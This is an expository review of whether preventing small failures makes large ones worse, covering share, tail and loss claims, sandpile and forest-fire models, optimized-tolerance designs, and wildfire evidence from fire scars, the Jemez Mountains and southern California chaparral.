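# Whether preventing small failures leads to larger ones: wildfire, levees, finance and automated systems

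## What it means to say that stability breeds instability

People who say that "stability breeds instability" in forests, rivers, banks and machines mean that preventing small failures makes the rare large ones worse. One reason to compare such different fields is a result about electricity grids. In *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, Newman, Carreras and colleagues simulated a continually upgraded transmission grid and found that efforts to prevent small blackouts can, in some cases, make large ones more frequent. In other cases, blackouts of every size could become rarer while the ratio of large to small stayed the same.

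The slogan "stability breeds instability" combines several claims that need different evidence. For example, a few huge fires may now account for nearly all the land that burns in a region. That would not show that huge fires have grown, let alone that the region would lose less if it stopped fighting fires.

### Terms

A small event is a failure that stays local and that someone soon repairs, such as a grass fire of an acre or a street without power for an hour. A large event spreads through much of the system. Suppression is any measure that prevents small events or ends them early, such as a fire crew, a levee, an emergency loan to a bank, or software that restarts a crashed server.

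Preventing small failures can appear to make large ones worse simply because of how "large" is defined. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, studied the outage records of five US electricity utilities. They counted an outage as large if its cost fell in the top tenth (for one utility, the top twentieth), and kept that cost threshold fixed to compare risk over time. Using the costliest tenth of each year's outages instead would be misleading. Suppose a utility has 100 outages a year and learns to prevent the 50 cheapest. The costliest tenth shrinks from ten outages to five, and the average cost of a "large" outage rises even though none of those five has changed.

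Event sizes in these fields often have a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. The physicist M. E. J. Newman (not the Newman of the blackout study) illustrates this with heights and cities in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. The tallest man on record stood 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. New York has eight million people and America's smallest town, by one count, has 52, a ratio of about 150,000. City sizes roughly follow a power law, in which the frequency of size x is proportional to x^−α. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail.

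A power law fixes how much of the total the biggest items hold. Newman derives the formula for wealth, but it applies as well to harm. If α is greater than 2, the costliest fraction P of events accounts for a share W of all harm, where

W = P^((α−2)/(α−1)).

The most harmful 1% of events cause a tenth of the harm when the power-law exponent α is 3, and about two thirds when it is 2.1. Harm can be that concentrated without any suppression, so a record in which a few fires do most of the damage is weak evidence that fire suppression is to blame.

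A heavy tail is also not enough to identify what produced it. Sandpile models, in which the same slow loading causes both small slips and large avalanches, generate power laws. But Newman reviews several other mechanisms that also generate them, and warns that other skewed distributions can look much like power laws. Although fires on US federal land between 1986 and 1996 ranged over six orders of magnitude in size, they fit a power law only if the curve bends down for the largest fires.

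The remaining terms describe the system that an event strikes. Exposure is the people, property or commitments that would be harmed if protection failed. Margin is the distance between the level at which people run a system and the level at which it fails. A power line that carries 80 units of load and fails at 100 has a margin of 20.

Fragility is the tendency to suffer disproportionately from a shock somewhat bigger than usual. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, illustrate it with a coffee cup, which suffers more from one heavy knock than from many light ones that add up to the same force. If H(z) is the harm from a shock of size z, then H(nz) is greater than n times H(z), up to the point where the cup breaks. They also argue that anything still standing must be nearly immune to small shocks and much more sensitive to large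 ones. The earth has close to 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day, and a house damaged by each in strict proportion to the earthquake's size would have fallen down long ago. By this reasoning almost everything is fragile to some degree, and the question is whether suppressing small failures makes it more so. Taleb and Douady single out bridges, nuclear plants and bank balance sheets, which engineers or regulators make robust up to a set level of stress and which may collapse beyond it.

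### Three claims about the same fires

Suppose a region has 100 small fires a year, each costing 1, and one large fire costing 100. Yearly losses total 200, and the large fire accounts for half of them. The region then hires crews who prevent 95 of the small fires. If the large fire still costs 100, losses fall to 105, and the large fire's share rises to about 95%.

That last figure is accurate and could make an alarming headline, but the large fire is the same as before, and the region loses little more than half of what it used to. The share claim has come true, in that suppression has raised the proportion of all harm that comes from large events.

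The tail claim is that suppression makes large events larger or more frequent. In the example, this is true if the crews' work raises the cost of the large fire above 100. The loss claim is that suppression raises total expected loss, even after counting the small events it prevents. The crews save the region 95 a year in small fires, so the region is worse off only if the large fire costs more than 195.

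| Case | Small fires | Large fire | Total loss | Large fire's share | Claims that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% | (baseline) |
| Suppression, large fire unchanged | 5 | 100 | 105 | 95% | share |
| Suppression, large fire half as costly again | 5 | 150 | 155 | 97% | share, tail |
| Suppression, break-even point | 5 | 195 | 200 | 97.5% | share, tail |
| Suppression, large fire well past break-even | 5 | 250 | 255 | 98% | share, tail, loss |

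Across the wide range from 100 to 195, suppression makes the large fire worse but is still worth having. Much of the argument over the slogan depends on whether a given system falls within that range or above it. The share figure barely helps settle this, because it rises only from 95% to 98% while the total goes from far below the old level to far above it.

Total losses can also rise because large fires become more frequent. If each large fire still costs 100, losses rise when there are more than 1.95 a year instead of one. A full account would also include the crews' wages. If these are 40 a year, the region breaks even when its one large fire a year costs 155.

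If suppression reduces the harm from small events, the loss claim implies the other two. Total loss can rise only if large events do more harm than before, in which case their share of the harm also rises. The tail claim, however, can be true when the other two are false. Suppose the crews also catch most of the fires that would have grown, so that a large fire comes every 25 years instead of every year, but causes a loss of 120 instead of 100. The tail claim is true because large fires are now bigger. But the region's average annual loss from large fires falls from 100 to 4.8, and their share of the harm falls to 49%.

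In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (2024), Kreider, Higuera and colleagues simulated thousands of fires under identical physical conditions, varying only the suppression. Without suppression, the largest 1% of fires accounted for 4% of the area burned. With the most aggressive suppression, they accounted for 91%, but the total area burned fell. Measured by area, then, suppression in that model increased the largest fires' share of the losses but not the total loss. Area is an imperfect measure of harm, though, because the fires that escaped suppression also burned more severely, and scorching the tree crowns on an acre does more harm than singeing only its undergrowth.

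Figures from real forests look much like the simulation's. In *The fire suppression bias*, the same team reports that the US Forest Service stops nearly 99% of fires before they reach 300 acres, and that the remaining 1% make up 98% of the area burned. But as Kreider and colleagues point out, hardly any landscape exists where people leave every fire alone, so the 4% figure for a landscape without suppression has to come from a model. If large fires would account for more of the burned area without suppression than the model estimates, then suppression explains much less of their current share.

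The loss claim is harder still to test, because it depends on the average cost of large events, and heavy tails make that average very unstable. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026), a study of power cuts, explains that the largest sample from a heavy-tailed distribution dominates the sum of the samples. It also says that the largest possible blackout is unlikely to have happened already. At one of the utilities Ahmad and Dobson studied, the threshold for a large event was $2.40 per customer served, and the costliest event in eleven years came to $3,523. On Newman's scale, the exponents for their five utilities run from about 1.7 to 2.5, and four of them are at 2 or below, where a pure power law has no finite average.

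Real costs have a ceiling, so Ahmad and Dobson capped them at the cost of a total blackout lasting a month. This made the average cost finite, but it was still nearly useless. Those four utilities would need at least a hundred times as many events to estimate it as precisely as they could estimate the average of the logarithm of cost. Their records cover 6 to 17 years, so collecting that many events would take many centuries.

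The rarity of large fires can hide the rise in expected loss. Suppose the region's large fire comes once in 50 years on average and costs 5,000, which is the same 100 a year in expectation, and suppression triples that cost to 15,000. Expected loss rises from 200 a year to 305, so the loss claim is true. In a typical year, however, losses fall from 100 to 5. The chance of 30 years without a large fire is about 55%, so after 30 years suppression would more likely than not look like a plain success.

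### Six routes to a worse large event

This arithmetic does not explain why putting out small fires would make a large one worse. There are at least six ways that could happen.

- Accumulation: something that small events would have discharged, such as dead wood, builds up until a large event releases it.
- Selective removal: suppression stops mild events more often than severe ones, so those that remain are severe on average.
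- Growing exposure: people build homes and businesses where protection has made it seem safe, and a failure of that protection then does more damage.
- Greater risk-taking: people who have seen few losses, or who expect someone else to bear them, borrow more or gamble more.
- Erosion of margins: managers see spare capacity standing idle and cut it, which brings the system closer to the point where it fails.
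- Lost information: people no longer learn from small failures where the system is weak or how to respond when it breaks.

Unlike the other mechanisms on this list, selective removal does not by itself make any individual event worse. In the example, it is the only mechanism at work when the crews prevent 95 small fires and the large one stays at 100. It can establish the share claim and raise the average severity of the remaining fires, but it cannot establish the tail claim on its own. Kreider and colleagues distinguish selective removal, which acts directly and immediately, from fuel accumulation, which acts indirectly and years later. Their comparison of 4% with 91% held fuel constant, so it is evidence of selective removal but does not test accumulation.

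Growing exposure increases the damage without changing the hazard. A levee does not make the river rise higher in a wet year, but the same flood does more damage if a town has grown up behind the levee. In this case the tail claim is true of flood damage but not of water height. In *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences*, a commentary on flood protection, Di Baldassarre, Kreibich and colleagues distinguish studies in which protection draws in people and valuable property from studies in which it makes people complacent, so that they prepare less. A growing town that keeps up its evacuation drills would have more exposure but no loss of preparedness.

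Safety margins can shrink even when nobody suppresses small failures. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes a model of firms that keep stocks of parts in case a supplier fails. Above a critical level of stocks, the economy absorbs such failures. Below it, one shortage causes another until the whole system is in crisis. Stocks cost money, so competition pushes firms to reduce them. Just above the critical level, crises are so rare that firms are tempted to trim a little further, which Bouchaud likens to the complacency the economist Hyman Minsky saw in calm markets. Suppressing small shortages would add to this pressure only by making those warnings even rarer. Firms with enough alternative suppliers can escape the fragile range altogether. Bouchaud acknowledges that work of this kind has so far produced more narratives than hard evidence.

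Any of the six routes can operate without the others. For example, fuel can build up in a remote forest with no houses near it, and a floodplain can fill with houses although no water has accumulated anywhere. Each route needs its own measurement, such as tonnes of dead wood per hectare, the value of property behind a levee, or a bank's debt relative to its capital. Each also needs its own remedy, because burning off undergrowth does not change where people build. Evidence for one route is therefore not evidence for another, even within a single field. Where several operate together, as they may in a dry forest full of new houses, an investigator cannot determine from the total damage which of them was responsible.

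## Sandpile and forest-fire models of suppressed small events

Physicists have studied accumulation with simple simulations in which load builds up steadily and only failures release it. Preventing small failures therefore keeps load in the system. Simple arithmetic then gives the average size of the remaining failures, but it rests on assumptions that real forests, grids and markets may not meet.

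### The sandpile

The standard example is the sandpile model, which Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced in 1987. In *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize* (2013), Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza placed it on a network in which each node has three neighbours. A node might stand for a power station or a bank, and a grain of sand for a unit of load.

1. Drop a grain on a node picked at random.
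2. A node can hold two grains. If it now has three, it topples and sends one grain to each neighbour.
3. Each moving grain has a small chance, ε, of disappearing on the way.
4. Any neighbour that now has three grains topples too, and so on until no node holds more than two.

The topplings that follow one drop make up a cascade, and their number is its size. Many drops cause no toppling at all.

If the network starts empty, most grains stay where they fall and the load rises. As nodes fill up, cascades run further and more grains disappear in them, until losses match additions. On a very large network with ε close to zero, the load settles at the critical point, where each toppling sets off one more on average. A cascade there may stop at once or cross the whole network, and cascade sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 3/2. This behavior is called "self-organized criticality" because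 the sandpile reaches the critical point through its own rules, whereas many physical systems reach one only if someone sets the temperature or pressure to exactly the right value. With a larger ε, the load settles slightly below the critical point, and the power law stops holding above some large cascade size.

### Counting the grains

Once the load has settled, one grain must disappear, on average, for each grain dropped. Each toppling sets three grains moving, and 3ε of them disappear on average. If ⟨s⟩ is the mean number of topplings per drop, counting the drops that cause none, then

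3ε⟨s⟩ = 1.

With ε = 0.05, the average is 6.7 topplings per drop. The equation does not depend on where the grains land, so steering them away from full nodes cannot change this average.

Noël and colleagues studied that kind of steering. Their controller sets only the probability μ that a new grain lands on a full node and starts a cascade. It cannot alter the network, the toppling rule or ε. Without control, μ is the fraction of nodes that are full. Because the mean number of topplings per drop stays fixed, cascades must have a mean size of 1/(3εμ). The table gives the results for ε = 0.05. Its last column comes from their formula for how crowded the network becomes, where a value of 1 would be critical.

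| Drops that start a cascade (μ) | Mean size of those cascades | Mean topplings per drop | Further topplings that each toppling after the first sets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 133 | 6.7 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 13 | 6.7 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.79 |

Avoiding cascades leaves full nodes next to other full nodes, so a cascade that does start can spread further. In simulations with a million nodes, holding μ at 5% gave the cascade sizes a heavier tail than leaving the pile alone, while raising μ to 99% made large cascades rarer and small ones more common. Suppressing failures can thus move a system that was safely below the critical point closer to it. Suppression also gets harder to keep up, because full nodes become so common that a new grain can hardly avoid landing on one.

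### Whether total harm rises

The tail claim is therefore true in this model. The loss claim depends on how harm grows with size. If a cascade of 100 topplings does ten times the harm of a cascade of 10, suppression doesn't change the total harm in the long run, because the number of topplings per drop is fixed. Every prevented toppling happens later as part of another cascade, unlike the 95 small fires a year that the region's fire crews prevented, which never had to burn later.

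Total harm rises if large cascades do more harm per toppling than small ones. Noël and colleagues modeled this in two ways. In one, each toppling does more harm once a cascade passes a tipping point. In the other, harm is proportional to the cascade's size raised to a power α greater than 1. With α = 1.5 and ε = 0.05, their formulas put the average harm from cascades at about 3.7 per drop when μ is 5% and about 0.19 when μ is 99%, a nearly twentyfold difference.

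Based on those figures alone, the controller should trigger cascades as often as possible. But both cost functions also include a benefit of 1 for each drop that causes no cascade, since a grid or an investment portfolio earns money on uneventful days. This benefit favours suppression, so the best μ lies between the extremes. In one set of calculations, the best μ was about 0.375 for the tipping-point function and 0.241 for the power function. With other parameters, the power function had the higher best μ, so neither value should be used to decide how many failures a real operator should allow.

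Parsaeifard and Moghimi-Araghi (2019), in *Controlling Cost in Sandpile Models Through Local Adjustment of Drive*, object to the benefit assigned to quiet, because a tiny earthquake is hardly different from no earthquake. When they left this benefit out of their own model, the cost of avalanches kept falling as they triggered more avalanches. An optimum between the extremes appeared only when they added a cost for finding the places to trigger. Whether some suppression is worthwhile in these models thus depends on the value assigned to quiet or the cost of intervention, which the sandpile itself does not determine.

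The balance also holds only in the long run. When suppression begins, less sand leaves than arrives while the load builds up. This reduction is real, but it cannot last because each node can hold only two grains. An observer who saw only those first years would conclude that suppression works.

### Fires on a grid

The forest-fire model of Drossel and Schwabl applies the same bookkeeping to trees. In *The self-organized critical forest-fire model on large scales*, Schenk, Drossel and Schwabl describe a square grid on which each site is either empty or holds a tree. At each step, an empty site grows a tree with probability p. Lightning strikes each tree with a much smaller probability f, burning it and every tree connected to it through a chain of neighbours. Growth has to be slow because, as *Scaling laws and simulation results for the self-organized critical forest-fire model* points out,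 new trees would otherwise sprout at the edge of a large fire while it was still burning, and it might never go out.

Let ρ be the fraction of sites with trees. In each step, p(1−ρ) trees grow per site. Lightning strikes fρ trees per site, and each strike burns s̄ trees on average. In the long run growth equals burning, so p(1−ρ) = fρs̄, and

s̄ = (p/f) × (1−ρ)/ρ.

*The Forest Fire Model Revisited* (Palmieri and Jensen, 2017) reports simulations in which tree density settled near 0.40 on large grids. At that density, the mean fire burns about 1.5 times p/f trees, where p is the tree growth rate and f is the ignition rate. If p is 1,000 times f, the mean fire burns about 1,500 trees. Preventing nine in ten ignitions then makes fires about ten times as large on average. The number of trees that burn per year hardly changes as long as the density doesn't, because as many trees burn as grow.

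The largest fires respond at least as strongly. Schenk and colleagues found that their size rises roughly as p/f to the power 1.1, so a tenfold cut in ignitions makes them nearly thirteen times as large. This happens because trees have more time between strikes to form connected clusters. A large fire leaves only about 8% of a patch's sites occupied, and the patch then fills up until lightning strikes it again. If the strike comes early, the trees are in small, separate clusters and the fire soon stops. Above a density of about 59%, one connected cluster spans the patch and nearly all of it burns. The model does not include fire intensity, so extra fuel makes fires larger but not hotter.

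Malamud, Morein and Turcotte (1998), in *Forest fires*, compared a forest-fire model with real fire records and found that fire sizes followed a power law in both. In the model, a computer drops trees on random sites of a grid and drops matches at a set "sparking frequency". When matches are rare, the grid fills with trees and a few very large fires burn most of them. They called this the "Yellowstone effect", after the national park where very large fires burned in 1988 following years of suppression. They thought suppression in the park had the same effect as a low sparking frequency in the model. The comparison suggests a cause for the 1988 fires but does not test it. Over most of the forested park, suppression became effective only once aircraft were available, thirty or forty years before the fires.

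Malamud and colleagues also proposed using the number of small and medium fires to estimate the risk of large ones, as seismologists do with earthquakes. But in their model, Malamud, Morein and Turcotte (2005), in *Log-periodic behavior in a forest-fire model*, found that small and medium fires followed a power law while large fires followed a different pattern at very low sparking frequencies. Schenk and colleagues explain that the patterns might differ because small fires mostly burn ragged clusters in sparse patches, while the largest burn whole dense patches. Small fires may therefore be least useful for estimating the risk of large ones where suppression is heaviest.

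Physicists now doubt that the forest-fire model is strictly critical. *Self-organization without conservation* (2009) reports that the most recent studies at the time found no general power law in the model, and Palmieri and Jensen argue that it moves around near a critical point without settling there. The case against suppression doesn't depend on strict criticality, because growth and burning balance whatever the distribution of fire sizes.

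### Triggering early and removing load

Noël and colleagues' controller needs data on which nodes are full across the whole network. Parsaeifard and Moghimi-Araghi tested what happens when people try to avoid failures using only local information. On a square grid where each site holds up to four grains, they picked a random site for each new grain, then put the grain on whichever of that site and its eight neighbours had the fewest grains. Avalanches of fewer than ten topplings almost vanished, but the largest grew from about 10,000 topplings to about a million. The grid had some 65,000 sites, so each site toppled more than ten times on average in the largest avalanches. With cost rising as avalanche size to the power 1.5, the average cost rose as much as fourfold. The opposite rule, putting each grain on the site with the most grains, cut the cost to about two thirds of its usual level.

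In a second sandpile model, toppling sites send their grains to random neighbours. The average amount of sand was almost the same under every rule, but avoiding avalanches made the largest ones much larger. Measuring only the total amount of sand would not have revealed this change.

Triggering avalanches early is much more effective when it is done where a large one could start. Cajueiro and Andrade (2013), in *Controlling self-organized criticality in sandpile models*, used a sandpile in which grains only move downhill. Their controller keeps a copy of one region and tests on the copy whether a new grain on any site would set off an avalanche of at least four topplings. If so, it pushes the grain already on that site downhill at once. This sharply reduced the number of large avalanches and took 0.32 interventions per time step. Raising the threshold to eight topplings reduced the interventions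 to 0.12 per time step but let more large avalanches through. When the controller instead set off full sites blindly, large avalanches became only slightly rarer.

Removing sand avoids the dilemma, because the load leaves without causing a failure. de Jongh, Boucherie and van Lieshout (2026), in *Optimal Local Interventions in the Two-Dimensional Abelian Sandpile Model*, show that a grain dropped on a given site cannot cause a larger avalanche in one pile than in another that has at least as much sand at every site. Taking sand away therefore never makes the next avalanche larger, although it may help only a little. In a block of three by three full sites with no full sites around it, a grain that lands in the block causes 9.11 topplings on average. Emptying the centre site lowers the average to 8. A grain that lands on any of the other eight sites still topples all nine, so the reduction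 comes entirely from the one grain in nine that lands on the empty centre and topples nothing.

The result of de Jongh and colleagues covers only the next avalanche, but the counting argument extends it to the long run. If someone removes r grains for every grain that arrives, cascades have to remove only the rest, so 3ε⟨s⟩ = 1 − r. Removing one grain for every two that arrive halves the number of topplings per drop, from 6.7 to 3.3. Doubling ε, the chance that a moving grain disappears harmlessly, would also halve it.

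Gang, Jia and Herniter (2021), in *Sand and fire*, tested regular removal on a grid of 400 sites. They emptied all the full sites at fixed intervals while dropping 64,000 grains. Emptying them once every 800 drops or less often made no difference, but at shorter intervals large events became steadily rarer. They present this as a model of prescribed burning, in which managers deliberately set small fires. In their simulation, though, the removed sand vanishes and never spills onto neighbouring sites, so the process is closer to removing wood than to lighting a fire that might escape.

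### Designs that fail under unexpected shocks

Large failures can also come from good design, without anything building up. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, imagine a forester who plants a grid of 32 by 32 sites and leaves some empty as firebreaks. The forester knows how likely a spark is at each site and wants to maximize the average number of trees that survive one spark. The best plan puts many firebreaks where sparks are common, creating small stands of trees, and few where sparks are rare, leaving large ones. More than 90% of the sites can then hold a tree that survives. Fire sizes are heavy-tailed here too, because the forester has accepted a small chance of losing a large stand.

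Suppose a forest of 1,000 trees has ten stands of 10 and one of 900, a layout based on a forecast that 99% of sparks will fall among the small stands. If each spark burns the stand it hits, the average loss is about 19 trees when the forecast is right and 811 when sparks fall evenly over the whole forest. Eleven equal stands would lose about 91 trees per spark wherever the sparks fell. Even if the forecast is wrong, the uneven layout has the lower expected loss as long as fewer than about 9% of sparks reach the large stand.

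Carlson and Doyle's optimized forests are also sensitive to small flaws. A single tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire through to the next stand. Random forests are not sensitive to such flaws or to changes in the pattern of lightning. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) likewise contrasts optimized forests, which are vulnerable to changes in the pattern of lightning, with self-organized ones, which are not. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) calls systems of this kind "robust-yet-fragile" and gives the internet as an example. Its servers handle swings in traffic well but are highly sensitive to bugs in the network software.

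This fragility is partly a design choice. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers commonly accept a lower yield to protect against flaws or multiple sparks. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, a reply to their work, finds that designing to avoid total ruin gives a more robust system than maximizing average yield, even if the designer makes no mistakes. In the example, a forester who could not tolerate losing 900 trees would move some firebreaks into the large stand and accept slightly larger losses from ordinary sparks.

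The two kinds of model imply different precautions. If load is building up, people should let some small failures happen or remove the load another way. In an optimized system, the forester should look for gaps in the firebreaks and for places where sparks might fall for the first time; letting more small fires burn would not help. Since both kinds of model can produce power laws, we cannot tell from a record of event sizes which precaution a real system needs.

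### Where the premises fail

The counting argument assumes that sand leaves the pile only by toppling and trees leave the grid only by burning. Real trees also rot, and people cut them down. Suppose each tree in the forest-fire model also had a chance d per step of dying and decaying. The number of trees that burn per site would fall from p(1−ρ) to p(1−ρ) − dρ. Preventing fires would make the forest denser, so more trees would rot and fewer would burn in total. The rare fire that did start might still be larger than before, so the tail claim could hold even while total losses fell.

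Input must also stay steady, as it does in the sandpile, where one grain arrives per round however full the pile is. In the forest-fire model, trees can grow only on empty ground, so a forest that stays full most of the time grows little and burns little in total, although a single fire may burn nearly all of it. Suppressing small financial failures might instead speed up borrowing, if lenders lend more freely after a long calm. The sandpile would then understate the danger.

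Finally, failures in these models don't lead to repairs or new rules. A node that has toppled a thousand times still holds two grains and has the same three neighbours. In reality, engineers strengthen lines that fail, as they do in the blackout simulations of Newman, Carreras and colleagues, and regulators change the rules after a crisis. Such repairs could offset the build-up, or make it worse if people repair only what has failed and small failures have become too rare to reveal weak points.

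The models also leave out much of what decides the size of a real event. On the grid, which trees burn depends only on where the spark lands and how the trees are arranged, not on the weather. If drought and wind drive the largest real fires, suppression may matter less than the model implies. Carlson and Doyle describe their own forest as "at best remotely connected with forest management". μ also doesn't correspond to anything that a fire service or central bank records, so the models cannot be used to determine how much suppression is too much. To apply them to a real system, an investigator would first have to show that the load rises where people suppress small failures, and that it does not dissipate in some other way.

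## Wildfire suppression, fuel and the severity of the fires that escape

Putting out small fires on mild days selectively removes them from that year's mix of fires, an immediate effect that Kreider and colleagues call the "suppression bias". It also leaves unburned fuel that can feed another fire years later. This fuel accumulation is behind what foresters call the fire suppression paradox, in which putting out fires now makes later ones harder to put out. Only fuel accumulation works like the sandpile, and it takes decades to have much effect.

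### The same fires under five rules

To isolate the effect of selective removal, Kreider and colleagues replayed the same simulated fires under five suppression rules. Each run had 1,000 ignitions, each with its own starting day in a 150-day season and its own sequence of wind and fuel moisture. Under the first rule, no fires were suppressed. The next three represented ordinary firefighting, with crews arriving after four hours, two hours or one. Under all three, crews easily stop gentle fires and can do almost nothing above a certain intensity. Earlier detection, for example by AI smoke cameras, would move a region towards the one-hour rule. Under the fifth rule, "progressive" suppression, crews let gentle fires spread fairly freely and concentrate on hotter ones, up to the same intensity limit.

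The team simulated every ignition at 25 levels of dryness with fuel fixed, then at 25 levels of fuel with dryness fixed. With 40 repetitions, each series contained five million fires.

In this experiment, the largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area under maximum suppression and 4% under none. Maximum suppression also more than doubled the average proportion of a fire that burned at high severity. It raised mean severity by the same amount as 102 years of projected drying without suppression. Under the progressive rule, the proportion burned at high severity was about a sixth lower than with no suppression.

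Suppression never made a fire in the model larger, because it only shortens the distance a fire spreads. Total burned area therefore fell, and measured by area the experiment supports only the share claim. The contrast between 91% and 4% is probably also too large. The simulated forest has uniform, continuous fuel, with no rivers or bare ridges, so an unsuppressed fire burns until the weather stops it. Real unsuppressed fires would vary more in size.

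As the fuels dried, burned area doubled in 14 years under maximum suppression, 39 years without suppression and 44 years under the progressive rule. It doubled fastest under maximum suppression because it started low. Crews stop nearly every fire in a mild climate, but as the climate dries, more fires become too intense to stop.

Suppose a region burns 10,000 hectares a year with maximum suppression and would burn 100,000 without it. After 14 years of drying, the area burned each year has doubled to 20,000 hectares with suppression, and would have risen by about 28%, to 128,000, without it. The percentage increase is larger with suppression, but the yearly burn has grown by 10,000 hectares instead of 28,000 and is still less than a sixth of what it would have been. A steep rise in burned area is therefore poor evidence that suppression has caused more land to burn.

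In the other series, with rising fuel, burned area doubled in 19 years under maximum suppression and in 94 years without it. Kreider and colleagues set the increase in fuel themselves. Putting out a simulated fire does not leave more fuel for later fires, so the simulations cannot be used to estimate how much suppression adds to fuel. The researchers think this omission makes their estimates of the harm conservative.

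### The fire deficit

Much of the evidence that fuel has accumulated comes from scars in old trees. A fire moving through grass and fallen needles often wounds a tree without killing it, and the scar's place in the growth rings shows the year of the fire. Parks, Guiterman and colleagues compared scars from more than 1,800 sites with maps of fires from 1984 to 2022 (*A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests*, 2025).

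Parks and colleagues found that these forests still burn less than they did before 1880, despite the recent rise in burned area. In 2020, a record year by modern standards, fire reached 6% of the sites, which was the average for a year before 1880. In 1748 it reached 29%. But they point to abundant evidence that fire severity is now unprecedented and that severe fires are destroying forests in many places. Fire scars form only on trees that survive, so the sites are probably weighted towards places where fires used to be mild.

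The Jemez Mountains of New Mexico have the densest sampling of fire-scarred trees in North America, with more than 1,200 trees at 110 sites. *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries* (Wion, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) reports 102 years between 1508 and 1899 in which fire scarred at least a tenth of the sites. The typical gap between such years was three years and the longest was 12. After 1899, no significant fire occurred for 78 years.

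Since 1995, fires have turned a quarter of this 240,000-hectare landscape from conifer forest into treeless ground. In earlier centuries, patches burned this severely were generally smaller than 300 hectares. To test whether fires as severe as today's could have burned in the past and gone undetected, Wion and colleagues placed modern-sized patches at random on a map, as if they had burned at some time since 1500. In an average 30-year window, the patches destroyed 38% of the sites with fire-scarred trees, and no arrangement left every site intact. The scarred trees survived for centuries, so no comparable fires can have occurred while they stood.

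The Jemez is good evidence for the tail claim. It also fits the loss claim if loss is measured in forest, because the old fires came often but killed few mature trees. Firefighters were only partly responsible for the lack of fire. The frequent fires had stopped by 1900, when livestock were eating the grass that used to carry them and Indigenous burning had largely ended. Organized suppression then helped keep fire out for most of the next century.

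*Are High-Severity Fires Burning at Much Higher Rates Recently than Historically* (Baker, 2015) disputes the wider claim that dry western forests now burn too severely. Baker used old land surveys and early aerial photographs to estimate how long severe fire once took to burn an area equal to that of a whole forest. The estimates ranged from 217 to 849 years. Between 1984 and 2012, severe fire burned at or below its historical rate in 42 of the 43 regions Baker examined.

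These findings are compatible with those from the Jemez. Losing a quarter of a landscape in 30 years implies a cycle of about 120 years, far shorter than any in Baker's range. Baker's compilation tentatively puts the earlier cycle there at about 500 years. So severe fire could have become highly abnormal in some landscapes while remaining ordinary across the West as a whole, at least until 2012. Baker's rates also don't account for patch size. One dead patch of 10,000 hectares counts the same as a hundred patches of 100 hectares, although seed from surviving trees can reach the middle of only the small ones.

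### Separating fuel from climate

Severe fires became common in the Jemez when the forest held decades of extra fuel and the climate was becoming warmer and drier. Wion and colleagues attribute the change to both. Kreider and colleagues separated the two influences in a simulation by changing one at a time. Without fire suppression, drying alone doubled the simulated burned area in 39 years, while extra fuel alone took 94 years, so drying had the stronger influence.

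That ranking depends on the assumed rates of change. Kreider and colleagues took the drying rate from a high-emissions climate scenario and the fuel rate from a model of dead wood in the western United States between 1980 and 2010. They also never raised fuel and dryness together, so they did not test whether a dry forest with heavy fuel burns more severely than the two separate effects would suggest.

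In real forests, researchers look for comparisons in which either fuel or climate stays roughly constant. The Jemez fire scars cover four centuries of wet and dry periods, and frequent mild fires continued through all of them. Drought alone evidently did not produce huge severe fires while regular burning kept fuel low. Today's heat might have produced them even with low fuel, since the record includes no comparable warming.

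Comparing different places in the present avoids that difficulty. Kreider and colleagues cite field studies in which fires were less severe in protected areas, which share the warming climate but tend to have less suppression. These comparisons still do not isolate the effect of fuel, because crews in protected areas also leave more of the mild fires burning, which lowers average severity even if fuel is the same. The areas may also differ from their surroundings in terrain and vegetation.

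### Chaparral and the Mexican border

The fuel-accumulation explanation has much weaker support in chaparral, the dense shrubland that covers the hills of southern California. In 1983 the geographer Richard Minnich argued that suppression caused the huge fires there. He compared satellite images of southern California with images of Baja California, in Mexico, where authorities put out fewer fires. The images seemed to show large fires in southern California and many small ones in Baja California. Minnich inferred that small fires had once kept California's brush in a patchwork of ages, with young patches blocking the spread of fire. Recently burned patches block fire in the same way in the forest-fire model.

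Keeley and Fotheringham (2001), in *Historic Fire Regime in Southern California Shrublands*, found a serious fault in the comparison. The images covered 1972 to 1980, but Minnich's map also included two very large Californian fires from 1932 and 1970. Without those fires, the two sides looked much more alike.

Southern California and Baja California also differed in many ways besides suppression. People in Baja California started up to five times as many fires, and southern California had up to twice the rainfall at similar elevations, so its brush probably grew faster. Southern California's massive fires are often driven by the Santa Ana winds, hot, dry gales that blow from the interior towards the coast and weaken south of the border. Farms in Baja California are smaller, and cattle graze much of the brush.

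Records from California also count against the fuel argument. Keeley, Fotheringham and Morais (1999), in *Reexamining fire suppression impacts on brushland fire regimes*, found that since 1910 fires had not grown larger and the area burned had not declined, and that large fires did not depend on old brush. As more people moved in, they started more fires, and firefighting seems to have roughly offset the increase. If so, suppression had created no fire deficit in the chaparral, so there is no reason to expect extra fuel.

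Keeley and Zedler (2009), in *Large, high-intensity fire events in southern California shrublands*, used more than 100 nineteenth-century newspaper reports to extend the fire history further back. They estimate that the Santiago Canyon fire of 1889 burned at least 125,000 hectares, before there was organized fire suppression in those mountains. Minnich and a co-author had used insurance claims to argue that the fire was far smaller. Keeley and Zedler reply that few people in the mountains would have had insurance, and that even at half their estimate the fire would rank among the largest in the state's history.

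Keeley and Zedler found no significant change over 130 years in how often fires exceeded 10,000 hectares. But four of the eight largest fires burned between 2003 and 2007. They suspect extreme drought was the cause, because these fires burned through brush of many ages, including young brush that should have stopped them according to Minnich's theory. Eight fires are too few to establish the cause.

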